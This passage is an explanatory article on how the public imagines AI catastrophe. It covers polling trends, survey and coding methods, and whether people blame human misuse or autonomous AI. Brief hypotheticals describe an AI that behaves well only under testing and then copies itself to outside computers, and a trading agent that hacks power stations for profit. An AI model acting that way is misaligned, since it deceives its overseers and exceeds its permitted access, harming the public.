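# How the public imagines AI could cause catastrophe

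## What an imagined pathway is, and how many people think AI catastrophe possible

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as writing, translating, programming and planning. Since OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, pollsters have repeatedly asked the public whether AI could lead to a catastrophe, and large shares of Americans say the possibility worries them. Far fewer polls ask what they think would happen.

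An imagined pathway is the chain of events a person pictures leading from today's AI to a catastrophe. Some people picture robots turning on their owners. Others picture a machine launching nuclear missiles, an economy with no jobs left, a public that can no longer tell true from false, or a public that has slowly forgotten how to do things for itself. Most of what researchers know about these pathways comes from the United States and Britain, and much of it concerns how worried people are rather than what they picture happening.

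### The parts of a pathway

Here is an invented but fairly ordinary answer to the question of how AI could cause a catastrophe: "The army will put a computer in charge of the missiles, it'll decide we're the enemy, and the whole thing will be over in a day."

A pathway has four parts: who or what acts, by what means, what harm results, and how fast. In this answer, a computer acts after an army gives it the job. It uses missiles, and in a day most people die, or perhaps everyone does (the answer is vague on that).

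Changing one part changes the story considerably. If a general gives the order and the computer only picks the targets, the same missiles kill the same people, but a person is to blame, and a rule against letting AI decide when to launch would not stop him. If the events take thirty years instead of a day, people have time to notice and object, but also time to get used to what is happening. An answer can also leave parts out, such as "AI will take over," which gives little beyond the actor.

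The harm at the end of the chain is an AI catastrophe if it is very large, affects a whole society and comes about by or through AI. A cyberattack by AI systems that left a country without electricity for a winter would count. The most extreme form is human extinction, for example from an AI-designed virus that nobody survives. The difference between the two matters for reading polls, because someone who fully expects the blackout can truthfully answer "not at all concerned" to a question about the end of the human race.

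Specialists use the term "misuse" for harm that people deliberately cause with AI, as when a terrorist group gets a chatbot to help it make nerve gas. "Autonomous AI harm" is harm that an AI system causes by its own actions, without a person intending it. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) might shut down a hospital's network because that was the quickest way to finish its assignment. The missile story is also an example of autonomous AI harm, because the army meant to give the computer control of the missiles but did not intend it to fire them at the army's own side.

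Enfeeblement, the gradual loss of human skill, judgement or control through reliance on AI, fits the scheme less neatly because nobody attacks anyone. An example is pilots who have let software fly for twenty years and cannot land the plane when the software fails. If there is an actor, it is everyone who relied on the software because it was convenient.

An expert threat model is a specialist's explicit account of who or what causes the harm, by what means, and why safeguards fail. For example, a company trains an AI system that behaves well only while it is being tested, so the tests miss the problem, and the system later copies itself to computers the company does not control. The missile story has no account of why safeguards fail. It leaves open why the computer would come to see people as the enemy and why nobody cut the power that day. The respondent can hardly be faulted for this,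 since few people give a pollster a full causal account, but lay and expert versions of what sounds like the same fear can differ most on this point.

### What a level of worry leaves out

If two people tell a pollster that AI is likely to cause extinction, the published results won't show that one pictured an army of robots and the other a collapsed economy, with mass unemployment followed by hunger and then war.

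Two people with the same picture in mind can also choose different answers, because "how concerned are you" is ambiguous. One person may take it as a question about how bad the event would be, while another may also factor in how likely it is. Concern and perceived likelihood differed in an April 2023 poll by YouGov, a British polling company. In that poll, 62% of Americans thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about one. For AI the figures were closer, at 44% for likelihood and 46% for concern, though the same people did not necessarily give both answers.

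Questions about specific harms come closer to describing a pathway, but still leave part of it out. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked each respondent about ten possible results of AI, chosen at random from a list of fifteen. On "the creation of harmful weapons", 44% were very concerned, but the question doesn't show whether they expected a government, a terrorist or the AI itself to use the weapons. On the replacement of human jobs, 45% were very concerned, though some may see this as a catastrophe in itself and others as a much lesser hardship.

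### How many people, on which question

The share of people who think AI catastrophe possible depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In that April 2023 poll, only 10% of US adult citizens called it impossible for AI to end the human race. But when YouGov (2025) asked Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three likeliest causes of human extinction from a list, 16% picked robots or AI, against 55% for nuclear war. When YouGov compared several Western countries, between 9% and 16% in each put robots or AI in their top three. These figures do not contradict the April 2023 result, because someone can be quite worried about AI and still leave it off a list of three. They do show that for most people AI is not the first cause of extinction that comes to mind, even when it is on the list.

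The most useful evidence of change over time comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". On April 3, 2023, 46% of 20,810 US adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The figure was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and had dropped to 36% by late 2024, according to Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a short write-up of YouGov's data for a marketing audience. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% again by June (YouGov, 2025). In the spring 2026 survey, conducted from March 31 to April 2, 45% were concerned (18% very and 27% somewhat), which is the latest figure for the whole adult population.

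The line dips and recovers, ending about where it began. The dip is probably real, because the fall from November 2023 to late 2024 was seven points, and a survey of about 1,100 people, the usual size here, has a margin of error of about four. The differences between 43%, 45% and 46% are well within that margin. The share very concerned has hardly changed, at 19% in April 2023, 18% that November, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in spring 2026. But the share not very or not at all concerned fell from 47% to 38% between November 2023 and spring 2026. Most of that fall was matched by a rise in "not sure", from 11% to 18%.

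It is harder to judge how far to trust the level of concern than the trend, but YouGov has tested the level. In its first April 2023 poll, the question came straight after one that quoted an open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback from critics on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll within days. This one asked first about human extinction from any cause and listed AI among eight other possible causes. It let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and asked the concern question only of those who had not said so. It also moved the question about pausing AI research to after the one about extinction. The result was again 46%, which is decent evidence that the alarming lead-in had not produced the first result.

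The second poll had a different problem. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then named causes, 46% were concerned about AI and 66% about nuclear weapons. Taken as statements about risk, these answers cannot all be right, because AI is only one of the ways humans could go extinct. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a broader event that includes it. Naming a cause gives people something to picture, which seems to make them more worried. In early 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race and, a few weeks later, 45% concerned that AI would. That gap is in the same direction but small enough to be chance.

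Earlier questions in the survey may have influenced the 2026 figure. In the published questionnaire, the extinction question is the last of thirty. It comes after the fifteen harms, several questions on whether AI could become conscious, and, immediately before it, one on whether respondents trust military leaders or AI more with decisions about deadly force. The 2023 experiment suggests that such context matters less than one might fear, but respondents had still just been prompted to think about AI weapons.

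### The polls of September 2026

Worry was high across several US polls in September 2026. They followed OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, and public warnings from people inside the industry. These results can't be added to YouGov's trend line to show a surge in worry, because the questions differ too much.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% also expressed concern, but about AI companies not going far enough to prevent serious harm to society, which a person could worry about without considering extinction. In a YouGov poll for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans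 worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In a poll for Politico, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, a phrase that covers more than a deliberate attack by AI, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant noted in *Politico* (2026).

"Could potentially threaten" is a much lower bar than "will cause the end of", so the difference between 45% in April and 73% in September does not show a 28-point rise in concern, and most of it may come from the wording. YouGov's own question, which it has since broken down by ideology, is better evidence of change. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern went from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, and from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Unless moderates became much less worried over the same period, the national figure has risen since 2023, though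 these numbers alone do not show by how much. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys on AI are snapshots and that comparable data over many years is rare.

### Why the pathway matters

The pathway a person imagines probably affects which warnings they find believable. Someone who thinks of AI catastrophe as a robot army can reasonably relax when they see no such army, and may take news that a program has broken into a company's computers as a story about hacking rather than a warning about AI. The pathway should also affect which remedies people favor. An emergency off-switch is an obvious answer to a machine that attacks, but it would not help if the economy had run out of jobs.

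Some indirect evidence suggests that believing AI catastrophe is likely does little, by itself, to make people treat AI as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without naming AI as a top issue. By subtraction, about 2% both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. Most of the 6% therefore did not think extinction likely, and presumably had some other harm in mind. The 25% may not care, as the title says, or they may have no clear idea of how extinction would happen and so find it hard to rank above the price of groceries. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

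The link between pathways and remedies looks weaker in practice than in theory. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, tested six policy proposals on respondents, who supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The firm's messages on AI policy covered a compulsory "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips. People evidently can favour an off-switch without having a catastrophe in mind.

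The firm could not make the catastrophe itself plausible to everyone. It argued that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The argument rests on who is worried and leaves out what would happen, to whom, and how. A version that described the steps might have convinced more conservatives, or it might have given them more claims to doubt.

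## How researchers find out what people imagine

Researchers can learn what people imagine in two main ways. They can ask an open-ended question, which people answer in their own words, and then interpret thousands of short answers. Or they can use a prompted list, which gives people possible answers to choose from or rate. A list is much cheaper, but it only shows how people react to dangers the researchers had already thought of.

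Elsey and Moss (2024) used the open-ended method in *British public perception of existential risks*. They asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain what was most likely to wipe out humanity, then sorted the typed answers with the help of a language model. They describe the procedure in detail from start to finish. Both work at Rethink Priorities, an American research organization.

### From the question to the typed answers

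The survey gave people three blank spaces to list the most likely causes of human extinction over the next century. The question didn't mention AI, so anyone who named AI did so unprompted. But because it asked only about extinction, people whose main fear was something like a winter without electricity had no reason to mention that.

The question provided three blank spaces, and about nine in ten people gave exactly three causes. Someone with only one real fear presumably added two more to fill the form, and the results count every answer equally, even a half-hearted one. The question also didn't ask how likely each cause was. As Elsey and Moss acknowledge, a person who listed AI may have thought all three of their causes were remote possibilities.

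When a survey question mentions AI, the way it describes AI can strongly affect the answers. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and estimated that 48% of the public expected more good than harm from AI. A few months earlier, Monmouth University had put the figure at 9%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities suspects made people imagine something hostile. The two surveys also offered different answer options, so the description may not explain the whole gap. Even so, researchers who want to know what people picture should probably avoid describing AI as computers that think.

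Elsey and Moss collected the answers between July 31 and August 2, 2024, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for small payments. People learned the topic only after opening the survey, so those with a special interest in the end of the world were less likely to sign up. The researchers removed 44 of the 1,496 people who began. Of those removed, 35 lived in Northern Ireland, which is not part of Great Britain, and the rest failed an attention check, typed nonsense or left the question blank.

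The researchers paid each person £0.30 for a task they expected to take two minutes. That is enough time to type "climate change", "nuclear war" and "asteroid", but not to describe a chain of events. Longer answers cost more to collect and take longer to read. Rethink Priorities had already left this question out of its large regular survey because handling the answers would have taken too much time and money.

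### The codebook

Coding means sorting free-text answers into categories, by hand or with a language model, using a set of written rules called a codebook. Elsey and Moss took their categories from a pilot survey, earlier research and the topics that interested them. They ended up with eighteen causes of extinction, plus one category for other answers and one for nonsense.

The totals depend on many small decisions about how to define the categories. "Disease" counts as a pandemic, but "cancer" does not. "Drought" goes under famine and water shortages, even if the person was thinking of climate change. "Robots", "AI" and "artificial intelligence" share a category, but "technology" has a separate one, so someone who typed "technology" while thinking of a machine takeover is not counted under AI.

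The breadth of the categories can change which cause ranks first. Climate change was the most common single category, at 58%, ahead of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%. But the codebook separates those weapons from war in general, and people who typed one seldom typed the other. When Elsey and Moss combined the two, war ranked first at 75%, ahead of climate change and other environmental problems, which together reached 65%. Pandemics (37%), asteroids and other cosmic events (25%), natural disasters (10%) and AI (9%) ranked lower.

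An answer can also fit more than one category. The British survey partly allowed for this by giving each person three boxes and assigning each box its own code. One code is enough for an answer like "asteroid", but "AI starts a nuclear war" fits two categories, and the published definitions have no rule for choosing between them. Whichever one the coder chooses, the results leave out either AI's role or the nuclear war.

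When an answer mentions several things, researchers usually give it several codes and report the share of people who mentioned each thing. The shares can then add up to more than 100%, so readers need to know which method the researchers used. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey that asked Americans to explain opposition to data centers in their own words. In their answers, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% mentioned quality of life, 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry, and 10% mentioned utility bills. One answer quoted under quality of life begins "Noise issues, energy issues and visual site". It could just as well count toward another category, and the article doesn't explain how the researchers coded such answers, so readers can't safely add the 28% and the 15% together.

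### Sorting the answers

Coding 1,452 sets of answers by hand is slow, so Elsey and Moss used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap language model from OpenAI, for the first round. The model assigned each distinct answer to a category and rated how well it fitted. The researchers then gave the model each answer again, with the chosen category and its definition, and asked whether the choice was appropriate. Finally, they sorted the answers by category and apparent fit, and a human coder confirmed or changed each decision.

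Elsey and Moss judged the model's work very good but had not fully tested it formally, so they thought a human check was necessary. The procedure is sensible, though its checks are not independent of one another. The same model did both automatic rounds, so a misunderstanding in the first could easily go uncorrected in the second. The human coder also saw the model's choice before deciding, and it is easy to accept a choice that looks reasonable. Sorting the list makes it easy to spot answers wrongly placed in the AI category, but it helps less with AI answers that the model put in other categories.

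Unclear answers to this question probably cause few coding errors, because most people who mean AI will type "AI" or "robots". The 9% is likely to be a good count of people who used such words. Answers about how a catastrophe would happen are harder to code. A language model might fill in the missing steps in "AI takes over" and code the answer as robots, even though the person didn't mention robots.

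### Checking agreement

The standard test of a codebook is to have two people code the same answers independently and compare the results. Elsey and Moss report no figure for this agreement. Many researchers who run the test report Cohen's kappa, because the simple percentage of matching decisions can be very misleading for a rare category.

Suppose two coders read 200 answers and decide whether each one mentions robots. Each coder marks 20 answers as "robots", and 15 of these are the same answers. Each has marked 5 that the other has not, and neither has marked the remaining 175. They agree on 190 of the 200 answers, or 95%.

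That sounds excellent, but two coders who marked answers at random would also agree most of the time, because both would leave most answers unmarked. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.95, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Each coder marks 10% of answers, so by chance both would mark the same answer 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and both would leave it unmarked 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Adding these gives a p_e of 0.82. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72, which means the coders' agreement is about 72% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

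If one coder marked nothing, the two coders would still agree on 180 of the 200 answers. Raw agreement would be 90%, but kappa would be zero.

The British survey would have this problem. About 9% of people named AI, but most people gave three answers, so only about 3% of answers were about AI. A coder who missed all of them would still match a perfect coder on about 97% of decisions about that category.

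Disagreement also affects the headline figure. In the invented example, each coder would report that 10% of answers mention robots. But only 7.5% of answers were marked by both coders, and 12.5% were marked by at least one. The sensible next step is to review the ten disputed answers, find out why the coders disagreed and rewrite the rule. However, a high kappa does not show that the rule is good. Two coders who counted every mention of "technology" as AI would agree perfectly and still overestimate how many answers mention AI.

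### Weighting

The people who answer online surveys don't match the country's population, so researchers weight their answers. Suppose people under 45 make up half of a sample but only 40% of the population, and 14% of them name AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, compared with 6% of the older group. The unweighted result is 10%. Counting each younger person as 0.8 of a person and each older person as 1.2 corrects the age balance and lowers the result to 9.2%.

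Elsey and Moss weighted their sample to match the population on age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election. They used raking, which adjusts the weights to match one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until all of them match closely.

Weighting cannot correct for differences the researchers haven't measured. For instance, people who do paid surveys online may know more about AI than other people of the same age and education. Elsey and Moss accept that their true uncertainty is therefore larger than their margins of error. The 2023 American survey is somewhat reassuring, because the estimates barely changed when Rethink Priorities added frequency of internet use to the weights. Where infrequent users did differ, they tended to be more concerned about AI. But that survey could not reach people who never go online, and it was done in a different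 country.

### How the format changes the result

Estimates of how many people see AI as a likely cause of extinction vary considerably with the question format. Before the British study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, asked Americans and Dutch people an open-ended question. Elsey and Moss cite its results, along with those of a 2023 YouGov poll that gave the British public a list to choose from. The table compares these results with the other surveys.

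| Survey | Country and date | Format | Share naming or picking AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | United States, before July 2024 | Free text, three causes | 7% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Netherlands, before July 2024 | Free text, three causes | 11% |
| Elsey and Moss | Great Britain, July–August 2024 | Free text, three causes | 9% |
| YouGov | Great Britain, 2023 | List, up to three causes | 17% |
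| YouGov | United States, August 2025 | List, up to three causes | 16% |
| Rethink Priorities | United States, April 2023 | List, one cause | 4% |

In Britain, 9% named AI in free text and 17% picked it from a list. The difference in format is by far the most likely explanation for most of this gap. The British list survey came about a year before the open-ended one, but for a decline in worry to explain the gap, fear of AI would have had to fall by almost half in that time. The American figures also show a gap of similar size in the same direction, even though there the list came after the open-ended question. Within each format, the results vary little. The three open-ended surveys gave 7%, 9% and 11% in three countries, and the two lists gave 17% and 16% in different countries about two years apart. Country and date may account for a few points, though some of that could be chance, since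 the Existential Risk Observatory's samples were smaller than the British one.

The gap in AI's scores is wider than it looks, because most people in the British study gave three causes, whereas Elsey and Moss estimate that most people in YouGov's poll picked two. All else equal, every cause should therefore have scored higher in free text than on the list. Climate change did (58% against 38%), as did pandemics (37% against 29%), but AI scored lower. It made up very roughly 8% of all choices from the list and about 3% of all the causes people typed.

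Elsey and Moss suggest two reasons, both of which they call speculative. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a pollster's list would ease that fear.

The 2023 American survey offers faint evidence for the second idea. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. When it asked people to guess how many others thought so, the median guess was 13%. People may have been admitting to less fear than they felt, or they may have been bad at guessing. Bad guessing seems likelier, because respondents filled in an anonymous online form and had nobody to feel embarrassed in front of.

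The free-text survey's codebook may also contribute to the difference. It did not count "technology" as an answer about AI, but someone who typed that might well have ticked "robots / artificial intelligence" on a list.

The 4% in the American survey of April 2023 comes from a stricter question, which let people pick only the single likeliest cause. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last of the five named causes, behind a pandemic at 8%. In an online discussion of the results, the researchers noted that many people might have put AI second, which the question would not have shown.

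YouGov's August 2025 list gives a rough way to test that idea. People who picked at least one cause chose about 2.3 on average. If the 16% who picked AI were as likely to rank it first as any of their other choices, about 7% of the public would name it as the single likeliest cause. In the other survey only 4% did, which suggests that AI is more often a second or third choice. This evidence is weak because the two surveys were more than two years apart and offered different lists.

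In the 2023 survey, only 4% of adults thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction, but 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. This is the clearest comparison because the same people answered both questions, so the difference can't be due to country or date.

A better test would randomly assign people to answer an open-ended question, choose from a list or give a rating, all in the same week. A commenter on a forum copy of the British study from Rethink Priorities asked for more systematic work of this kind.

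### A prompted list of harms from AI

A survey can also name AI from the start and ask people to rate its possible consequences. ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos did this in a poll of 2,545 US adults between October 9 and 13, 2026. Ipsos uses a probability-based panel, whose members it selects at random instead of letting people sign up. The results below come from *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a copy of ABC's report on the local news site The Pulse of NH.

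| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share calling it a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Increasing economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The margin of error is about two points for questions asked of everyone and nearly three for several asked of half the sample. All the gaps between neighboring rows are larger than that except the one between job losses and decisions, so those two should count as roughly equal.

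"High risk" in the table probably combines the answers "high" and "very high". 聯合新聞網's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a Taiwanese article on the Post's version of the poll, reports that about a third of Americans rate the risk of extinction high or very high. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech article, combines the same two answers for job losses.

The choice of which answers to combine can greatly change a poll's headline figure. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, almost twice the 33% in the ABC poll. But Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* breaks down the 63%, with 20% seeing a "significant risk" and 17% calling it "almost certain". Together these make 37%, close to the ABC figure. The two polls probably found much the same level of fear and grouped the answers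 differently.

People rated each item separately, so one danger could not crowd out another as it can when they have three choices. The ratings are therefore a good measure of how serious people think each listed harm is. They are less useful as a guide to what people imagine, because the pollsters chose the five items, none of which mentions robots, weapons or false information.

As with the harms YouGov listed in spring 2026, the items often don't specify who causes the harm, so the hacking could be done by a program or by a criminal using it. Some ratings also probably reflect views that have little to do with AI. Among Democrats, 66% saw a high risk of greater inequality, compared with 36% of Republicans. People who disagree about how serious a problem inequality is will tend to disagree about this item too, whatever they expect AI to do. The parties were closer on the risk of losing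 the ability to make decisions without AI, which 68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans rated as high.

### Asking how it would happen

None of the questions above asks people to explain how AI would cause a catastrophe. The British study asks what could end humanity, while the ABC poll asks how risky certain outcomes are. Other open-ended surveys have asked why people consider AI risky, as Pew Research Center did, or why they reject a public warning about extinction. The answers can include parts of an explanation, but only if people happen to volunteer them. The September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll comes closer to showing who or what people think would do the harm. It found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. How either would do the harm is still unclear.

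A direct question might read: "Suppose that AI led to a catastrophe that killed very many people or left society unable to function. How do you think that would come about? Please describe what would happen. If you don't think it could happen, or have no idea how it would, please say so." Respondents have to accept the catastrophe for the sake of argument, which could push skeptics into inventing a story, so the last sentence lets them say they doubt it or don't know. The question should come early in the survey, before any list that could suggest answers.

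The codebook could follow the four parts of a pathway. The draft below is meant for answers of a sentence or two.

| Part of the pathway | Codes | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actor (all that apply) | People using AI to do harm; AI causing harm that nobody intended; no attacker; not stated | "No attacker" covers ordinary use of AI, such as firms replacing staff or people relying on it too much |
| Means (all that apply) | Robots; nuclear weapons; biological or other weapons; hacking; job losses; surveillance or false information; enfeeblement; other; not stated | Use "robots" only if the answer mentions a machine with a body |
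| Harm (the most severe one) | Extinction; mass death; collapse of society; loss of human control; lesser harm; not stated | "Take over" by itself counts as loss of control |
| Speed (one) | Within a year; over several years; not stated | Use only if the answer gives some indication of time |

Three more codes apply to whole answers: "could not happen", "no idea", and "film or book", which is for answers that name a story without describing it.

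A respondent might write, "Some terrorist gets it to design a virus and we're all dead before there's a vaccine." A coder would record the actor as a person using AI to do harm, the means as a biological weapon, and the harm as extinction, if the coder takes "we're all dead" literally. Speed is harder to code because the answer gives no date. One coder might reason that a vaccine takes months and choose "within a year", while another might choose "not stated". If coders often disagreed in this way, kappa for speed would be low, and the coding rule would need an example.

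A second person writes: "First it takes all the jobs, then people riot, and the rich send the robots in to deal with them." This answer needs two codes for the actor, because there is no attacker when the jobs disappear, but the rich are the attackers when they send in the robots. It also needs two for the means, job losses and robots. The harm is the collapse of society, and the person doesn't say how fast it happens. A computer search for the word "robots" would group this answer with stories of machines rebelling, although these robots are doing what their owners want.

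The third answer is "Skynet, basically." Skynet is the military computer in the *Terminator* films that starts a nuclear war and then sends machines to hunt the survivors. A coder who knows the films could fill in nearly the whole pathway from that name. But under the rules the coder records only "film or book" and marks everything else "not stated", because the person may have meant the entire plot or just that computers will turn on us one day. Asking what Skynet would do is a better way to find out which they meant than any rule.

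## Whether people blame human misuse or AI acting on its own

In two American polls from September 2026, people worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. The *Terminator* films show AI acting on its own, since Skynet starts a nuclear war without anyone ordering it to. If a general had used Skynet to start the war on purpose, the destruction would be the same, but a person would be to blame.

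### One blackout, two causes

Suppose a country loses its electricity for a month in winter and thousands of people die.

In the misuse version, the AI system does what its user wants at every step. A hostile government wants to weaken the country, so it gets a capable AI system by building one, buying access or stealing a copy. It tells the system to look for weaknesses in the software that controls the power grid, and the system finds them faster than the grid's engineers can repair them. The system's developers may have trained it to refuse such requests, but the government has removed that training from its copy. The power goes off when the government gives the order.

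In the autonomous version, an AI agent causes a blackout that nobody wants by pursuing a firm's goal in a way the firm didn't intend. The firm trades electricity. It gives the agent access to its accounts and the internet, and tells it to make as much money as possible. Prices rise when power stations stop, so the agent hacks into several stations and shuts them down. The firm's staff notice only that profits are up. By the time they find out why and switch the agent off, the grid has collapsed, and engineers need weeks to restart it.

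The two versions call for different precautions. An AI system that always did what its user wanted would have prevented the trading firm's blackout, but it would still have carried out the one the hostile government wanted. Keeping powerful systems away from hostile governments might have prevented that government's blackout, but it would not have affected the trading firm, which was an ordinary customer.

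### What the September polls found

In a Quinnipiac University Poll published on September 30, 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned about "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity", and 33% about "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

The Quinnipiac University Poll normally has interviewers call random landline and cell phone numbers, which reaches some people who would never join an online panel. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, a short report on a partisan Lebanese site, lists a sample of 1,202 adults surveyed from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The margin on the gap between two answers is wider, about six points here, and the 19-point lead for misuse is well outside it.

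Many of the 52% who chose misuse were also concerned about AI systems threatening human survival. In the same poll, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could do so (38% very and 35% somewhat). Since 73% and 52% add up to 125%, at least 25% of adults, or about half of those who chose misuse, must have been in both groups. The true overlap is probably larger. Some of these people may have pictured AI systems under human control, since the survival question did not say who would be in control.

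YouGov asked 2,051 adults about the two worries separately in a poll for CBS News, conducted from September 16 to 18 with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use AI to harm others. Because respondents did not have to choose between the two worries, the results show that many people have both.

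Quinnipiac's forced choice shows which fear is stronger, and here it agrees with the ratings, but it can't show how much weaker the other fear is. Suppose one person rates her worry about misuse at nine out of ten and her worry about autonomous agents at eight, while another person's ratings are nine and zero. Both would be in Quinnipiac's 52%, but separate ratings would show that they disagree almost completely about autonomous agents.

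In both questions, the "humans" who would do the harm could be terrorists, criminals, the Chinese army, the American army or a chief executive. CBS News' video report *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* says that a large portion of Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm humans. That fits the hostile government in the first blackout, though it doesn't show that people fear foreign states more than criminals or companies at home.

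Autonomous harm was not the leading fear in either poll, even though both followed news of AI agents breaking into other organizations' computers. The news may still have increased that fear, since misuse could have led by, for example, 40 points a year earlier. Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure for the choice between humans and agents. It does give one for whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and opinion on that had barely changed since March.

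An older poll shows that worry about dangerous uses of AI was already common, but not whether the balance between blaming human misuse and blaming AI acting on its own has shifted. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), which reports a poll for an American advocacy group, found that 63% of 2,000 adults believed AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, while 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question gave developing weapons and "blackmailing users" as examples. A terrorist might develop the weapons with AI's help, but the blackmailer could be a criminal using a chatbot or the chatbot itself. The 63% probably includes some people who were thinking of AI acting on its own, even though the question was about how AI could be used.

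### What a choice between two culprits leaves out

Many disasters happen without anyone intending harm, because engineers make mistakes, managers ignore warnings, or companies rush to keep up with competitors. These causes have no obvious place in Quinnipiac's choice between people using AI "to do harm" and AI agents doing harm by themselves.

Adding some history to the example of the trading firm's blackout shows the difficulty. Suppose the company that built the agent had a test for whether its agents would break into other people's computers. The test took six weeks, and a rival was about to release a similar product, so the managers skipped it. They did not want anyone to die. They may even have wanted to run the test, and would have run it if the rival had promised to do the same. The agent then carried out the same attack as in the first version of the example.

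Under the usual definitions this is autonomous AI harm, because no person intended the attack. But carelessness and competition were also causes, and a respondent who pictured the whole story might reasonably see the managers as the most important part. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC that avoids this problem by asking about control instead of blame. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The question applies to this blackout however people divide the blame, but it offered no competing answer, and few people would call human control unimportant.

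The table shows how someone who expected this particular blackout might answer each question.

| Question | Likely answer from someone who expects this blackout |
|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, or about autonomous agents? | "Agents" fits the attack, but a person who blames the managers may say "humans" |
| CBS News: worried that AI will act on its own to harm people? | Probably yes, although the agent was after money and the deaths were a side effect |
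| CBS News: worried that people will use AI to harm others? | No if the harm has to be deliberate, yes if carelessness counts |
| Demand Progress: could AI be used in dangerous ways? | Yes |
| The Pulse of NH, reporting the ABC poll: how high is the risk of AI hacking secure systems? | High |
| Los Angeles Times, reporting the AP-NORC poll: how important is it to keep AI under human control? | Very important |

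Only the Quinnipiac question requires this person to leave out half of the story. Two people imagining the same blackout could be split between the 52% and the 33% because one was thinking about the attack and the other about the skipped test.

A deliberate attack can also turn into an autonomous one. Criminals might tell the agent to cut off one town for an hour and demand a ransom, and the agent might shut down the whole region because the regional controls were easier to reach. The criminals meant to cause harm, but not across the whole region, so someone who pictures this case could choose either answer with equal reason. Quinnipiac lists no answer for people equally concerned about both, and some of the 12% without an opinion may have been in that position.

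Other results from the same poll suggest that people do care about careless companies. In the poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Independent standards would more obviously address a company skipping a safety test than a hostile government building its own system. But people could support such standards for many reasons, including a general dislike of the industry, so these results are only weak evidence of the causes they have in mind.

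A fairer question would add two answers, one for careless or rushed companies and one for "all of these about equally". It would also ask people to describe the event they had in mind, so that researchers wouldn't have to guess what people imagined from their choice of answer.

### Who gets the blame when AI is involved

An experiment on language comes closer to showing how people divide blame. Critics have long complained that journalists and companies describe AI in human terms, such as saying that a program "thinks" or "decides". This language might lead the public to see software as an independent actor and blame it instead of the people behind it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

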